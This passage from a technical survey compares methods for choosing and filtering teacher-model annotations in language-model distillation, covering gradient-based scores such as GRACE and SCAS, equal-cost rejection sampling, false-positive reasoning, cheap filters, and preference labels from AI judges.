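A *gradient* measures how the student's loss on an answer responds to a small change in each parameter. It has a size and a direction, which describe how training on the answer would change the student. Panigrahi and colleagues use the student's gradients on a sample of an annotator's answers and combine two simpler measures.

*G-Norm* is the average squared size of the gradients. A low value suggests that the student needs only small changes to fit the annotator's text. *G-Vendi*, from *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025), measures how widely the gradients spread over different directions. It rescales the gradients to equal length, finds the share $\lambda_j$ along each direction $j$, and computes the entropy $-\sum_j \lambda_j\log\lambda_j$. Two equal shares give 0.69, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. A wide spread suggests varied data, but nonsensical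 text is also varied. The Llama student's annotations of its own data had a higher G-Vendi than any other annotator's.

Panigrahi and colleagues' score, *GRACE*, divides the sampled questions into $C$ parts, normally ten. It measures the size of the gradients in one part and their spread in the others, then averages over the parts:

$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_j \frac{s_{ij}}{\lambda_{ij}+\varepsilon}$$

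Here $s_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient of part $i$ along direction $j$, $\lambda_{ij}$ is the share of the other parts' gradients along that direction, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better. Suppose one part has a squared gradient of 0.5 along each of two directions. If the other parts' gradients are also split evenly between the directions, the inner sum is about $0.5/0.5 + 0.5/0.5 = 2$. If they are split 0.9 to 0.1, it is about $0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.6$.

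GRACE therefore penalises large gradients, especially in directions that the rest of the data rarely covers. Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that, for one simplified training step, GRACE limits how much the student can depend on any single question. Heavy dependence would suggest that the student is memorising its examples.

They tested GRACE with 15 annotators at eight temperatures, using four answers to each of 512 questions. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama student on GSM8K, its rank correlation with the results was 0.86, compared with 0.44 for loss and 0.11 for the annotator's own accuracy. Choosing an annotator by GRACE had a regret of 0.3 points, compared with 7.7 for choosing the most accurate annotator, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With a 3-billion-parameter student on the harder MATH problems, GRACE's correlation was again above 0.85, but its regret was 3.9 points, compared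 with 5.9 for the most accurate annotator.

GRACE can also help choose a temperature. The best temperature for the GSM8K student was 0.8 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen annotator and 0.4 with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and GRACE selected 0.9 and 0.5. But GRACE can be misleading when an annotator repeats itself, because repetitive text is easier to predict and so produces smaller gradients, even if the student learns nothing useful from it.

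### The learning cost of a correct answer

GRACE picks one annotator for all the questions, whereas *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) chooses an answer to each question separately. Its method, *Student-Centric Answer Sampling* (SCAS), looks for answers that the student can learn with small changes to its parameters. For mathematics it considers only correct answers, so wrong ones cannot be chosen for their low loss.

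For any table of weights in the student, let $z_i$ be the input to it at token $i$, and $g_i$ the correction that training sends back at that token. The squared size of the gradient is

$$\sum_i\sum_j (z_i\cdot z_j)(g_i\cdot g_j)$$

Some pairs of tokens lie within the answer, some link the answer to the question, and some lie within the question. Hu and colleagues ignore pairs within the question, which contribute almost the same amount whichever answer follows. Computing the corrections for every candidate would be expensive, so they use average losses in their place:

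$$S = (1-w)\,d_A^2\,\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2 + w\,d_A d_Q\,(\mu_A\cdot\mu_Q)$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the student's average losses on the answer and the question, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The vectors $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are the averages of the student's internal representations of the answer's tokens and the question's tokens. Suppose $w = 0.5$, $d_Q = 2$, $\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2 = 0.4$ and $\mu_A\cdot\mu_Q = 0.3$. The formula then gives $0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20$ for an answer with a loss of 0.5, and $0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50$ for one with a loss of 1. Answers with equal loss can also get different values, because the student may represent their tokens differently.

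For each question, SCAS ranks the answers by cost and picks one at random from the fifth with the lowest costs. It trains the student on the selected answers, recalculates the costs for the updated student and repeats the process. Always picking the lowest-cost answer worked less well, as did ranking by loss alone.

Thirty annotators supplied the mathematical answers. Over six tests, students trained on answers chosen by SCAS averaged 24.2 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 52.4 for the 3B model and 60.3 for the 7B. GRACE came second for all three models, 3.2 to 3.5 points behind. Two of the tests covered general requests, for which SCAS chose among ten answers from a single annotator, Llama-3.3-70B, so its gains on those tests came from choosing better answers rather than a better annotator.

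Some of the other methods did surprisingly badly. On GSM8K, the 7B student scored 89.4% with SCAS but only 20.6% when Hu and colleagues selected correct answers by perplexity. These students had already been through instruction training, and the main comparison does not include their scores before the new training. SCAS may therefore have done better partly because it did less damage to the students' existing abilities. Kajitsuka and colleagues suspected the same of the better annotators for similar students.

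### Scores that contradict each other

GRACE predicted results much less well when Yang and colleagues tested it than when its developers did. The table compares the strength of the rank correlations in three experiments.

| Predictor | Xu and colleagues, general requests | Panigrahi and colleagues, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues, long reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's own score | – | 0.11 | 0.23 |
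| Student's loss or perplexity | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Best measure of answer quality | 0.87 | – | 0.65 |
| CAR | 0.89 | – | – |
| GRACE | – | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| RSR | – | – | 0.86 |

RSR in turn did poorly in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where its students scored 6 to 13 points lower on average than those of SCAS. The two methods rank answers in nearly opposite orders. On mathematical questions, SCAS's ranking was close to a ranking by the answers' true gradients, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.90. RSR's correlations were between −0.64 and −0.84, so it tended to rank answers with large gradients higher.

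Both methods may suit the students they were designed for. Yang and colleagues trained base models, which had a lot to learn from long reasoning traces. Hu and colleagues' students could already follow instructions, so small changes may have been safer. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, so developers have reason to be cautious about using any of these scores on a different kind of student.

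High correlations can also make a score look more useful than it is. In another test, Yang and colleagues used 200 traces from each of six annotators to choose an annotator for each of five students. The annotators that RSR ranked first had an average regret of only 0.6 points, compared with 4.3 for GRACE and 5.0 for loss. But for every student RSR ranked Qwen3-30B-Thinking first, which had the highest benchmark score of the six, so choosing by benchmark score alone would have given the same result.

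### A different annotator for each question

SCAS needs answers from every annotator before it can choose among them. *PerSyn*, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, avoids most of this expense by choosing an annotator before it answers. It starts with 2,500 questions that all the annotators have answered and gives each answer a combined score:

$$r = 0.6\,r_{\text{quality}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{learnability}}$$

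Learnability is the negative of the student's loss. A reward model scores quality for general requests. For mathematics, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. PerSyn then trains a small model, the *router*, to predict from a question alone which annotator's answer would score best. Each annotator answers only the remaining questions that the router assigns to it. For 50,000 questions and 19 annotators, this takes about 95,000 answers instead of 950,000.

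The table shows average results on six benchmarks, three for general requests and three for mathematics.

| Student | Strongest annotator | Annotator chosen by CAR | PerSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.5 | 32.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.8 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.5 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4 | 33.0 | 34.8 |

For four of the five students, most of the improvement over the strongest annotator came from using CAR to choose a better single annotator. Choosing separately for each question added another 0.9 to 1.8 points. Leaving quality out of PerSyn's score hurt the students more than leaving out learnability, which fits with loss contributing little to CAR.

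PerSyn sent only a small share of the mathematics questions to annotators that write long reasoning traces, but some hard questions required them. When Zhang and colleagues reassigned those questions to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that model answered only 7.4% correctly, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's average fell by 1.3%.

Yang and colleagues also found only a small benefit from choosing a trace separately for each problem. With 33 traces per problem, selecting one by RSR beat the best single annotator for four of five students, but never by more than 1.2 points. Selecting one at random was 6 to 8 points worse than the best single annotator, so mixing annotators does not help by itself.

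### How much the choice depends on the student

An annotator that works well for one student often works well for others. *Polyglot Teachers* compares ten annotators in six languages, using 240 students trained from the base model OLMo 3 7B. Its PG-Score combines the students' PGR with four measures of the data: the variety of the instructions, the variety of the answers, the base model's perplexity on the answers, and a judge's ratings. Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.73, Aya Expanse 32B 0.71, and Llama 3.1 70B 0.14. When the researchers repeated the comparison with base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the rankings of the annotators for different students correlated at 0.57 to 0.87.

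PG-Score cannot replace training a trial student, because the score includes the student's results. The researchers also used a simple regression to predict those results from the data alone, and it explained about two-thirds of their variation. That figure may overstate how well the regression would choose an annotator, because PG-Scores differed more between languages than between annotators. Every annotator scored much higher in German than in Arabic. A regression can therefore do well by separating easy languages from hard ones, even if it can't identify the better annotator within a language.

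In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), the annotator and the student tended to give high probability to the same solutions, especially when they belonged to the same model family. Students learned more from the correct solution to which the annotator gave the highest probability than from a randomly chosen correct one. A developer can therefore reuse the annotator's saved probabilities instead of scoring every solution again for each student.

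Choosing an annotator from the student's own family is a reasonable but unreliable default. In *Polyglot Teachers*, an annotator from the student's family ranked first or second for the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo students. Llama annotators did poorly even with a Llama student, probably because they were weak in the languages tested. In Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments, the 1-billion-parameter Llama student also learned more from a Qwen annotator than from any Llama annotator.

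Further training can make the choice of annotator matter less. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, students trained on annotations from GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 19.8 and 22.8 on the main benchmark after supervised fine-tuning, and 24.5 and 24.6 after reinforcement learning. On a related benchmark, however, they still scored 9.1 and 13.8 after reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore compare trial students after that stage, and on more than one benchmark.

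## Filtering annotated data and spending the annotation budget

Hu and colleagues need several correct answers to the same question so that they can choose the one that suits a particular student. Developers usually get these by *rejection sampling*. The annotator answers each question several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to differ. A verifier checks every answer, and the developer trains the student on those that pass. The number that pass depends on the annotator's ability and on how many attempts the developer can afford, so a weaker but cheaper annotator can partly compensate by making more attempts.

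### Coverage, diversity and false positives

*Coverage* is the share of questions for which at least one answer passes. If an annotator solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers rarely know $p$, so they draw a larger number of answers, $M$, count the correct ones, $c$, and average this estimate over the questions:

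$$\text{coverage@}k = 1-\binom{M-c}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $M$ are all wrong. *Diversity* is the average number of different correct solutions per question. A *false positive* is a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the false-positive rate is the share of passing solutions that are false positives.

Suppose a strong annotator solves a question with probability 0.6, while a weak one costs a third as much and solves it with probability 0.3. For the price of one strong attempt, the developer gets three weak ones, at least one of which succeeds with probability $1-0.7^3 = 0.66$. On a harder question, the strong annotator might succeed with probability 0.2 and the weak one with probability 0.02. Three weak attempts then have only a 0.06 chance of producing a correct answer, because extra attempts add little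 when each one is almost certain to fail.

False positives reduce the weak annotator's lead on the easier question. Suppose 10% of the strong annotator's passing solutions have wrong reasoning, so it gives a sound solution with probability 0.54. If 20% of the weak annotator's passing solutions have wrong reasoning, its three attempts give at least one sound solution with probability 0.56, still slightly higher. At 30%, that probability falls to 0.51. The weak annotator still supplies more sound solutions on average (0.63 against 0.54), but also more flawed ones (0.27 against 0.06).

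### Equal-cost sampling

Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, suspected that developers preferred strong annotators because earlier comparisons had given every annotator the same number of attempts. They gave each annotator the same amount of computing instead. A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ arithmetic operations per token, so if both annotators write equally long solutions, the numbers of attempts $S$ should satisfy

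$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\,S_{\text{strong}}$$

Bansal and colleagues compared training data from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B on equal sampling budgets, which allowed the 9B model three times as many attempts. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, the 9B model made three attempts and the 27B model one on the low budget, rising to 30 and ten on the high budget. They kept the solutions with the right final answer and trained each student for the same number of steps, whichever model's data it used. On the low budget, the 9B model's data had 11% higher coverage and 86% higher diversity, but its false-positive rate was 7% higher.

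They also compared two commercial models, matching them by price because Google does not publish their sizes. In August 2024, a million tokens of output cost $10.50 from Gemini 1.5 Pro and $0.30 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so Flash got 35 attempts for each one by Pro. In a cheaper version of the comparison, Flash got only five attempts for each one by Pro, at about 15% of Pro's cost. The table shows how much higher each student's accuracy on MATH was when it trained on Flash's data instead of Pro's.

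| Student | Gemma2-9B, low budget | Gemma2-9B, high budget | Flash, 35 attempts | Flash, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 31.6% | 19.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 14.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

These gains are relative, so a 6% gain would raise an accuracy of 30% to 31.8%. Even Gemma2-27B learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. The large gains with Flash are probably due in large part to Pro having only one attempt, which covered 61% of the problems, compared with 81% for Flash's 35 attempts. On the easier GSM8K problems, the Gemma-7B student's gain from the smaller annotator fell from 4.2% on the low budget to 1.3% on the high one, as both annotators came close to solving all of them.

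When Bansal and colleagues gave both Gemma annotators one attempt per problem, the 27B model's data produced better students. A stronger annotator can therefore be the worse choice on a fixed budget even when each of its answers is better for training.

The calculation also depends on the length of the solutions. With the compute a larger model uses for one solution, a reasoning model a third of its size can generate three solutions of the same length, but only 1.5 if it writes twice as many tokens per solution.

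### Harder tasks and larger gaps

Later experiments suggest that cheap annotators lose their advantage on difficult tasks. In *An Empirical Study on Strong-Weak Model Collaboration for Repo-level Code Generation* (2025), o3-mini fixed 33.7% of a set of software problems for $46. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fixed 14.3% for $4. Running it repeatedly, at a total cost of $48, raised this to only 23.3%, even with a perfect checker picking out the successful attempts. The study did not train students on the results, but the stronger model would have supplied solutions to more problems for about the same money.

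The difference can carry over to the student. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a student trained to write proofs that Rust programs are correct. It reached 39% with training data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% with data from the lighter o4-mini. The comparison does not report matched costs, so more attempts by o4-mini might have closed some of the gap.

Bansal and colleagues also found limits in their tests on short programming exercises. With the high budget, the two Gemma annotators had similar coverage, and the 27B model's data was better for the Gemma-7B student.

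An annotator may fail some problems on every attempt. *HEAL* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B failed all 64 attempts on about 13% of the hard problems in AIME 2025. Rejection sampling discards these problems, although the student might learn most from them. HEAL instead gives the annotator the known answer or some guidance as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to the answer. Students did better with this method than with ordinary rejection sampling, but a hint also makes it easier to reach the right answer without sound reasoning. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) makes use of software agents' failed attempts by filtering out only the wrong steps.

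Giving every question the same number of attempts wastes money on easy ones. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheme with two attempts for easy problems, ten for harder ones and a hundred for the hardest. A developer can also combine a weak annotator with a strong one. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy is to sample the weak model first, then spend the strong model's budget where the strong model is expected to improve correctness most.

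In the earlier example, making three weak attempts, then one strong attempt if all three fail, covers the easier question with probability 0.86 and uses the equivalent of 1.34 strong attempts on average. Making one strong attempt, then a second if the first fails, covers it with probability 0.84 and uses an average of 1.40 strong attempts. Once the weak attempts have failed, a strong attempt has a 0.6 probability of covering the easier question but only a 0.2 probability of covering the harder one, so the hardest questions are not always the best use of the strong annotator.

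Mixing the annotators without such a rule is less promising. When Bansal and colleagues split the high budget evenly between the two Gemma models, two of the three students did worse than when trained on data from a single annotator.

The cost of training matters too, because a developer pays it again for every new student. *Learning from Contrasts* (2026) describes a more expensive way to make data, in which one model searches for solutions and a stronger one analyses why some succeed and others fail. The method produces 30,000 examples, whereas ordinary sampling methods use about 590,000, and this cuts training from 192 GPU hours to 10. After two students, the savings cover the extra cost of making the data.

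### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, can make a cheap annotator look better than it is. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step for false positives, which are correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. These were more common on harder problems, and more common when measuring coverage than when a reward model picked one solution. Smaller annotators do not always produce more false positives, though. On AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics had a lower false-positive rate than Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

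In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted false positives into six kinds. One is numerical coincidence, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Another is the "miracle step", where the solution jumps to the right answer without deriving it. They suspect the model has often memorized the answer. When a model had to answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds of false positive.

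Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions, a small model had reached the right answer only this way. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers to these questions, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, while o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose the questions to provoke such errors, so these rates are poor estimates for ordinary data.

It is unclear how much false positives (correct answers reached through flawed reasoning) harm a student. Bansal and colleagues' students reasoned no worse after training on the cheaper annotators' data, despite its higher false-positive rate. But Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students' reasoning, and Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at detecting such flaws.

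### Filtering without a verifier

Many questions have no known answer to check against. One substitute is *self-consistency*, which treats the most common answer among several attempts as probably correct. The developers of *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents in the physical world, drew four solutions per question and favoured questions whose solutions agreed. This removes lucky guesses but not mistakes that the annotator makes every time. On the software problems, choosing by agreement left Qwen2.5-Coder-14B at 15 to 16%, although choosing among the same attempts with a perfect checker could have achieved 23.3%.

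Filtering by agreement between annotator and student can help when the annotator is the weaker model. *SwS* (2025) drops problems on which the two models consistently disagree, because the annotator may be wrong. A student that already outperformed its annotator improved further when trained on the filtered data. The filter also discards problems that the annotator gets right and the student always gets wrong, which might have been useful.

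Another option is to have a reward model or judge score the answers. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments without known answers, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong, and filtering with a judge reduced this to about 25%. In this setting, the 27B model's data was slightly better than the 9B model's, with or without the judge. Flash's data still beat Pro's, but without filtering, two of the three students did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the larger number of wrong solutions in the larger set. The case for a cheap annotator therefore depends largely on having a reliable way to remove its wrong solutions.

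Filtering can also fail to improve the student. *OpenThoughts* had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, then compared ways of selecting half of them. In mathematics, students scored 61.4 on benchmarks when a GPT model selected the answers and 64.8 when the selection was random. No filter clearly beat keeping all the answers in any of the three subjects, although the unfiltered set was twice as large. Filtering may not help because it removes hard questions along with wrong answers. Selecting the questions was more useful. Keeping difficult questions improved code results by 6% over random selection, and keeping questions with long answers improved mathematics results by 4%.

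A more capable verifier does not always filter data better. In *SynthRL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student that reasons about images averaged 57.2% when it verified the new training questions itself, 55.7% when Gemini 2.0 Flash verified them, and 55.8% with no verification. Unlike Gemini's attempts, the student's own also showed which questions were difficult enough for it.

Checking can still be a good use of a strong model. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o performed equally well on 181 mathematics problems whether it solved them itself or checked 64 attempts by the small model Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o used 193 tokens per problem for checking and 483 for solving, not counting the computation for Qwen3-4B's attempts.

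A developer can save more by using the strong model only for doubtful cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the best policy has two thresholds. A cheap check accepts answers that score above the upper threshold and rejects those that score below the lower one, and the expensive check decides the rest. Raising the upper threshold lets fewer wrong answers through, and lowering the lower threshold rejects fewer correct answers, but both changes increase the cost.

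*Context-CoT* (2026) filters answers from six annotators more strictly, using a judge with a hidden scoring guide to check the reasoning as well as the final answer. This filter still does not screen for harmful traits that a student could pick up from correct answers.

### Superfiltering

A filter can be much weaker than both the annotator and the student. In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to select training data for LLaMA2 students with 7 and 13 billion. Their score measures how much an instruction $x$ helps the filter predict the answer $y$:

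$$\text{IFD}(y\mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

Here PPL is the answer's perplexity, measured with the instruction in the numerator and without it in the denominator. If the instruction lowers the perplexity from 20 to 10, the score is 0.5. If the perplexity falls only to 18, the score is 0.9, which suggests a more difficult example. A score above 1 means the instruction makes the answer harder to predict, so the two may not match. Superfiltering keeps the examples with the highest scores below 1.

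GPT-2 selected 2,600 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Human raters compared a 7B student trained on this subset with one trained on the full set. On 100 instructions, they preferred the first student 50 times and the second 32 times. When GPT-4 rewrote Alpaca's answers, the same comparison was nearly even, at 49 to 46. Filtering probably helps less when the annotator's answers are already good.

Part of the result reflects how repetitive Alpaca is. GPT-4 judged the student, LLaMA2-7B, on a scale where 1 means as good as when trained on all the data. The student scored 0.94 when trained on a random 5% of the data, 1.13 on GPT-2's selection, and 1.30 on its own selection. Scoring the examples to select from them took GPT-2 8 minutes and LLaMA2-7B 161 minutes. Size alone probably doesn't explain LLaMA2-7B's advantage as a filter, because the selection by GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters,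 led to a score of only 1.06, lower than the smaller GPT-2's. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B ranked the examples similarly, with a correlation of 0.68, but only 28% of their selections overlapped.

The student's loss can also help determine what to annotate. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that selects examples where the student has a high loss on its own answers, then has the annotator write similar ones. This method used data at least as efficiently as having a language model score the examples, and often more efficiently. Neither this method nor Superfiltering checks whether an answer is correct.

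### Price and access

Spending more on the same annotator eventually stops helping. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model-written preference data, which consists of pairs of answers marked as better and worse. A synthetic pair cost one or two cents, and a human pair an estimated $1.30. On requests for help, students got most of their improvement from the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data. More data brought little further benefit, and one student got worse.

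Banerjee and colleagues think the limit was set by the quality of the single 8-billion-parameter model that wrote all the text. If so, a better annotator might have helped more than additional text, but they did not test one. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three students beat their best result with synthetic data on these requests, but none did on summarisation.

For some jobs, a weak annotator is preferable even if a stronger one costs no more. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter student learned more when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the worse answer in each preference pair than when the student wrote it, scoring 3.1 points higher on code and 1.9 points higher on mathematics.

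Developers may also save money by dividing the work between models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) describes a pipeline in which DeepSeek-R1 cheaply writes long reasoning traces and Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates them into a strict format for logical checking. Claude converted 68.9% of a sample of 103 traces perfectly. The open models tested converted fewer, so they would need more traces to produce the same amount of data.

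Banerjee and colleagues used only *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, partly because this let them count every token and use the same version throughout. A company that sells access to a model can change the model or its price in the middle of a project.

A commercial service may also withhold the reasoning traces that a student needs for training. *OpenThoughts* recounts that training small models on long reasoning traces became possible when the traces of models such as Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 became visible. If a service returns only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning, a developer can ask for a written explanation, but it may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

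Contracts can rule out an annotator. OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid customers from using its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, and also forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks". Its services agreement repeats the ban on competing models, "except for a Permitted Exception". A small classifier for a company's own invoices is unlikely to compete with OpenAI, but a general-purpose assistant probably would. A developer building such an assistant may therefore have to use an open-weight annotator, even if a closed model would produce a better student.

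## Models that judge: preferences, critiques and token scores

When a judge model filters data, its judgements only determine which answers the student is trained on. Developers can also train the student on the judgements themselves, which may be choices between two answers, scores for whole answers or scores for every token. The student then learns from the annotator's judgements without copying its text, so in principle an annotator can improve a student that already writes better than the annotator does.

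### How a comparison trains a student

Suppose a judge reads two answers to a request $x$ and prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. One way to use this choice is to train a reward model $r$ by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model scores the answers 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is $\sigma(1)=0.73$. The student then generates new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

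*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. It trains the student on the pairs themselves, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the student before this training, $p_\theta$ is the student now, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the two ratios. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta=0.1$. The loss depends only on how large one ratio is relative to the other, so it can also fall while both answers become less likely.

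### From human preferences to model preferences

Developers first collected these choices from people. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers replaced the human labels for harmfulness with the choices of a model that compared answers using a short written list of principles. They did this partly so that AI systems could help supervise other AI systems. Their reward model still learned about helpfulness from human choices, so the experiment did not show how well model preferences work alone.

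*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used Google's PaLM 2 models to compare reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the same procedure using a model's feedback (RLAIF). Human raters preferred RLAIF summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time and RLHF summaries 73% of the time, and were evenly split between RLAIF and RLHF summaries. The researchers estimated that a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. *UltraFeedback* (2023) is a public dataset of model feedback. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on it alone agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time, over six percentage points more than earlier open reward models.

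Laboratories soon made model feedback a routine part of training. For Phi-4, Microsoft had GPT-4o compare answers from two GPT-4 models and from Phi-4. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), GPT-4o had to list each answer's faults before rating its accuracy, style and detail. Anthropic's current principles are in a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors. Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank responses, and Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on these conversations and rankings.

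Developers don't always choose the largest judge. The *Apertus 1.5* team (2026) needed a judge for their open model's online DPO, in which the student keeps writing new answers for the judge to compare. They chose Qwen3.6-27B over the older and larger Qwen3-235B, which needed four servers. The smaller model averaged 84.0% on one test of judges and 76.5% on another, compared with 77.5% and 76.1% for the larger one.

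### Labeller size in RLAIF

Lee and colleagues used language models of different sizes to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. They measured how often each model's choices matched people's, and how often it chose the same position, first or second, after they swapped the summaries.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Same position chosen after swap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 78.0% | 18% |
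| PaLM 2 S (small) | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 62.7% | 56% |

People agree with one another on 73 to 77% of such pairs, so the large labeller seems about as reliable as a person. This comparison somewhat overstates its reliability, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller was confident.

The students differed much less than the labels did. Both students were XS models. Raters preferred the student's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time when the large model supplied the labels and 68% of the time when the XS model did. That difference was not statistically significant, and both figures were 59% after a correction for length.

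A much smaller change in agreement seemed to matter more. When a better prompt raised the large labeller's agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, raters preferred the resulting student in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after correcting for length. Yet the reward model trained on the better labels matched people's choices less often than the one trained on the original labels (74.2% against 77.9%). Agreement with people is therefore only a rough guide to how useful a judge's labels are, and it doesn't show what kinds of errors the judge makes.

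### Random and systematic errors

Count each label for some good quality, such as accuracy, as +1 and each label against it as −1, and let $m$ be the average with perfect labels. If a judge is right with probability $a$ and errs at random, the average becomes

$$a\,m-(1-a)\,m=(2a-1)\,m$$

The errors shrink the signal without changing its direction. When the signal is weak, chance moves an average of $n$ labels by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the developer needs roughly $1/(2a-1)^2$ times as many labels to detect it as reliably as it would without errors. That is 1.6 times as many at $a=0.9$ and 4 times at $a=0.75$, while at $a=0.5$ no number is enough. If all the errors in Lee and colleagues' experiment were random, the XS labeller would need about five times as many labels as the large one.

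Collecting more labels does not remove a judge's systematic preference. Suppose people's preferences imply that a short answer scores 0.5 higher than a long one, but the judge adds 1 to the score of whichever is longer. People choose the short answer 62% of the time, while the judge chooses it only 38% of the time. In a set of ten labels from the judge, the majority favours the short answer about one time in eight. In a set of a thousand, it almost never does, so a student trained on the larger dataset learns the wrong preference more reliably.

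Lee and colleagues countered position bias by showing the labeller each pair in both orders and averaging the results, so a labeller that always chose the second summary would favour neither summary overall. The XS labeller's strong position bias therefore wasted labels more than it misled the student. Swapping the order does not correct a preference for length, because the same answer is longer in both orders.

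Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help much, because its errors are not independent. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 sampled explanations and verdicts per pair, agreement fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the temperature. A small set of human labels can reveal a bias that the judge's answers share. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formally analyzes the case where there are a few human labels and many from a model whose preferences differ from people's.

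A student can exaggerate a consistent preference far beyond what its training examples show. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it averaged 81. SFT on the three-heading answers instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4. A judge that slightly but consistently favors a stylistic feature could cause a similar exaggeration in a student.

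### Whether a better judge gives a better student

The same extrapolation can be useful. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student to prefer answers from Qwen2.5-3B to answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its average on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, well above the 3B model's 57.5. They assumed that the larger model's answer was always better, without using a judge. When GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, it agreed with this rule 80.5% of the time, and the student trained on its labels averaged 62.9. If a developer can choose pairs whose answers differ clearly in quality, a strong judge may add very little.

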